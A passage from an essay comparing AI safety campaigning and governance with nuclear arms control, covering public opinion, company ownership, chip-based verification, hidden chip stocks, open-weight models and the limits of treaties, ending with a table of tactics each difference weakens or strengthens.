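On the other hand, AI campaigners can argue in public before a disaster, which Niels Bohr and the Chicago scientists could not do, and they have already won a lot of support. Krueger (2026) reports in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that most Americans would support US AI companies pausing until Congress acts, even with Chinese competition. This may overstate support, since Krueger founded a non-profit that warns the public about AI, and the nuclear freeze did worse at the ballot box than in some polls. Even so, it is more support than the atomic scientists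 had before Hiroshima, when hardly anyone knew what they were working on.

The harm from AI may also arrive more gradually. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI to nuclear winter, the slow cooling that could follow a nuclear war, more than to the war itself. It warns that equating AI with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. If the harm does build up slowly, campaigners may never have a single shock to organise around. They would have more chances to gather evidence and win partial rules, as long as the damage stayed reversible, but a ban would lack a threshold as clear as the detonation of a bomb.

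### Companies instead of governments

Governments built nuclear weapons, owned them and decided what the public could know about them. Frontier AI is built and sold by private companies. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. More than a billion people use AI, so restricting it could take away something voters use at work, unlike the INF Treaty, under which the superpowers scrapped missiles.

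Money is a serious obstacle, but private ownership gives campaigners tools that their nuclear predecessors lacked. A government can regulate a company without disarming itself. California can sue OpenAI and pass its own AI laws, but it could never have limited the number of American warheads. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Campaigners also have many more opportunities to influence domestic policy.

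AI safety campaigners can also use local politics. Krueger reports that 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 midterms went against the industry. A local decision can stop a data centre from being built, whereas the nuclear freeze votes of 1982 only advised Washington. Krueger thinks voters were objecting to AI itself, but that is harder to establish, because many people who don't want a data centre nearby still use chatbots.

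AI companies would also object to inspections that might expose their trade secrets. The United States once rejected a proposed method for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). AI companies' trade secrets are worth far more than the information at stake in that case.

### A tool with many uses

A nuclear warhead has one purpose, but the same AI model can tutor a child, write software and help plan an attack. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that such models make it easy to turn civilian AI to military use and hard to distinguish civilian from military AI, so governments may misread each other's intentions. An agreement covering only military AI would therefore be easy to evade, while one covering all powerful AI would restrict civilian uses that people value.

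AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* concludes that the nuclear comparison is a poor basis for policy, partly because AI has no ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium that suppliers can withhold. That claim is too strong for the largest models, which need huge numbers of advanced chips, but it is right about smaller ones.

AI's many uses can help campaigners as well. Nurses, writers and parents all have their own reasons to want limits on it, so a coalition doesn't have to depend on fear of extinction. A treaty could also offer countries more in return for joining. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps its members with peaceful nuclear technology, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications. Many more countries would probably want those applications than have wanted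 nuclear reactors.

### Hopes of a decisive lead

Arms control experts based their argument about stability on each superpower's ability to destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They do not expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean.

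Leaders who expect superintelligence to give them a lasting advantage have much less reason to accept limits. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that monitoring gives each side early warning of what the other is doing. A country that is behind would welcome this, but the country ahead would be helping its rival catch up.

The American nuclear monopoly is a reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* includes the monopoly among the episodes people now use to think about superintelligence. The monopoly lasted only four years and did not force Stalin to accept the Baruch Plan. Unlike an atomic bomb, however, a superintelligent system might improve itself and widen the lead. The rival would also still have its nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed, have written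 about whether AI could weaken the protection those weapons provide.

Some strategists want to create mutual vulnerability deliberately. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a country that tried to build superintelligence alone could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps, each of which depends on the one before. Two of them are that China would attack an American project to avoid being disempowered, and that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument would have only about a one-in-three chance. MAIM also requires each country to notice the other's progress in time and attack first, whereas nuclear deterrence requires only that each be able to retaliate.

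AI campaigners have a different argument for restraint, which is that if nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. This argument could help persuade governments to limit AI, as the stability argument helped persuade them to limit missile defence, and experts could present it to both governments in unofficial talks. But officials would have to take the claim about AI largely on trust, whereas they could see what a warhead would do to their own cities.

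### Months instead of decades

Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate the 1972 treaties, wrote with the political scientist Graham Allison in 2023 that AI differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies lead its development, it is digital, and it advances much faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats their warning that the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish.

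Nuclear treaties took years to agree. The test ban was signed five years after the Geneva experts' meeting, and the zero option took six years to become the INF Treaty. AI forecasts can fail much faster. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. An OpenAI paper on international security considers what would happen if a century's worth of military science took place every decade, and suggests that the closest parallel is the early Cold War.

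An agreement that names particular capabilities could be out of date before any parliament ratifies it, so a technical body should be able to update the details. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA could adopt some new inspection methods by majority vote, while changes that each country had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

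The speed of AI development has one advantage for a protest movement. Each wave of nuclear protest lasted only a few years before its supporters drifted away. If the most important decisions about AI come within the next few years, one wave of protest might be enough.

### Counting chips instead of warheads

Nuclear inspectors measure physical things. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the INF Treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model is dangerous. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet give answers that all experts would accept.

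Baker suggests checking the hardware instead. The proposal applies only to training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. Countries would declare where those chips were, and inspectors would visit the data centres to count them and look for tampering. A mechanism in each chip, such as a log that nobody could alter unnoticed, would help show whether a training run had followed the rules. Inspectors would also need ways to find undeclared chips.

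Nuclear inspectors have managed comparable tasks. The superpowers told each other where their missile bases were and let inspectors stand close to secret warheads under covers. Baker found that the strongest verification system for each main type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, though hardly anyone has tried to cheat these systems. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but anyone can check the public nuclear record.

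Weaker inspection systems did fail. The IAEA at first concentrated on the sites that countries had declared, and missed secret ones in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Part of Iraq's weapons programme was in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and other countries discovered it only after defeating Iraq in 1991. The agency then gained stronger powers, but it still often can't say whether a country has undeclared nuclear activity. For 2021, it reported that it was still checking in 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted the stronger rules.

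Baker concludes that AI verification could become only about as hard as nuclear verification if governments and companies prepare for it. They would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and soon start a limited inspection system whose powers they could extend quickly when politics allows. The superpowers similarly allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones.

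Daley is less optimistic about secrecy and considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Better analysis of chip records would catch more cheating, but it would also reveal more about how each country trains its models. Sharing less would leave some doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement would use to demand more inspections. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the same problem over test ban inspections.

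#### What a hidden stock of chips could do

Krueger and 26 other researchers have proposed a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Krueger says the team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing AI chips.

Even a small share of hidden chips could matter during a pause on AI development. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips and 10,000 of them, or 0.1 percent, stay hidden. If a leading company needs 200,000 chips for three months to train its best model, the hidden chips would take five years to do the same work. If better methods halve the computing needed each year, a cheater who waited two years before starting could finish in 15 months, three and a quarter years after the pause began.

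A pause of this kind would provide more time but could not last indefinitely without further measures. Inspectors would have to lower the permitted size of training runs as methods improved, and would eventually have to look for quite small clusters. Even so, hidden chips are less dangerous than hidden warheads. A country that kept ten warheads in a disarmed world could use them the same day, while a country that hid chips would need years, during which someone might find them or an employee might reveal them.

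#### Copies and enforcement

Copied model weights are harder to track than uranium. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Inspectors can account for uranium because removing it leaves less behind, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so checking for missing weights would not reveal the copy.

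Detecting every violation would not ensure that violators were punished. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA can only report violations to its members and the UN Security Council. China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, can each veto action there. Like the American-Russian treaties, an agreement between them would probably depend on each side's ability to stop complying if the other cheated.

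Insiders may be more useful for monitoring frontier AI than they were in nuclear inspections. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. A large secret training project would need many skilled people, and some of them might report it if the law protected them.

### Models that anyone can download

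Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and change the models. Klyman and Piliero argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that this has no nuclear equivalent. Nuclear facilities are few and visible. A company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, and users can cheaply remove the model's safety features.

Open-weight models are close behind the leading closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best one, from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is larger.

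A gap this small between American and Chinese developers complicates any halt by one country. Suppose American companies stopped for a year and a Chinese developer was three months behind. If it kept up its speed, it would finish the year nine months ahead. If it slowed to half its speed because it had been learning from American models, it would finish three months ahead. At a quarter of its speed, it would draw level at the end of the year. So the case for an American pause depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on copying American models, and nobody outside those companies knows this well.

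A mutual halt would avoid that problem, but people could keep adapting the models already in circulation. This takes far less computing power than training them did, probably too little for inspectors to notice. An agreement would therefore need to restrict the publication of new weights as well as training, and to take effect before any open model became dangerous. If an open model were already dangerous, governments could only try to defend against it.

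Open weights help independent critics. A researcher who has lost access to a company's private models can still demonstrate a danger on an open model a few months older. That evidence would be weaker if the company said its own model was safer, but others could repeat the test.

### Where AI campaigners have it easier

The supply of advanced chips is probably their greatest practical advantage. Few companies can make these chips, which gives governments a place to apply controls. Sastry and colleagues, in another of the works that Hatz reviews, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But a country would find it extremely difficult to make its own chips in secret, and large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power.

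The people building AI say it is dangerous, whereas Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission told Americans that fallout was fairly harmless. Sam Altman has called for an international regulator, and Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have said they would slow down if others did. Campaigners can quote them to politicians who think the fear is science fiction. But these warnings can also help the companies, because a chief executive who says AI is dangerous can then argue that a responsible company should build it first.

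Finally, no country relies on superintelligence yet, so there is no arsenal to dismantle. Stopping would still be expensive because investors have paid for data centres in the hope of more capable models, and it gets harder with every year of spending. Negotiators also have less to trade. Reagan could offer to remove missiles in return for the SS-20s, but a country with no superintelligent system can only promise not to build one, which makes verification more important.

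The table sets out which nuclear tactics each difference makes weaker or stronger for AI campaigners.

| Difference | Tactic it weakens | Tactic it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| The worst harm is still disputed | Stigmatising the technology | Public warnings before the first disaster |
| Harm and capability grow gradually | Campaigning after one great shock; a ban with a clear threshold | Winning rules step by step |
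| Private companies own the technology | Relying on talks between governments | Lawsuits, state laws and local ballots |
| AI earns large revenues and has over a billion users | Abolition | Consumer boycotts |
| One model has many uses | Bans on military use alone | Broad coalitions; sharing benefits with countries that join |
| Leaders hope for a decisive lead | Arms control based on mutual vulnerability | Unofficial expert talks about losing control |
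| Progress takes months | Detailed treaties that take years | A short, intense protest campaign |
| Anyone with access can copy the software | Inspections that count physical items | Protecting insiders who report violations |
| Open-weight models are close behind | A freeze by one country | Independent experts who test models in public |
| Few companies can make advanced chips | None | Inspections and controls on suppliers |
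| AI leaders voice the danger themselves | Accusing the builders of denying it | Holding leaders to conditional offers |
| Nobody has a superintelligent system yet | Trading away existing weapons | A mutual halt |
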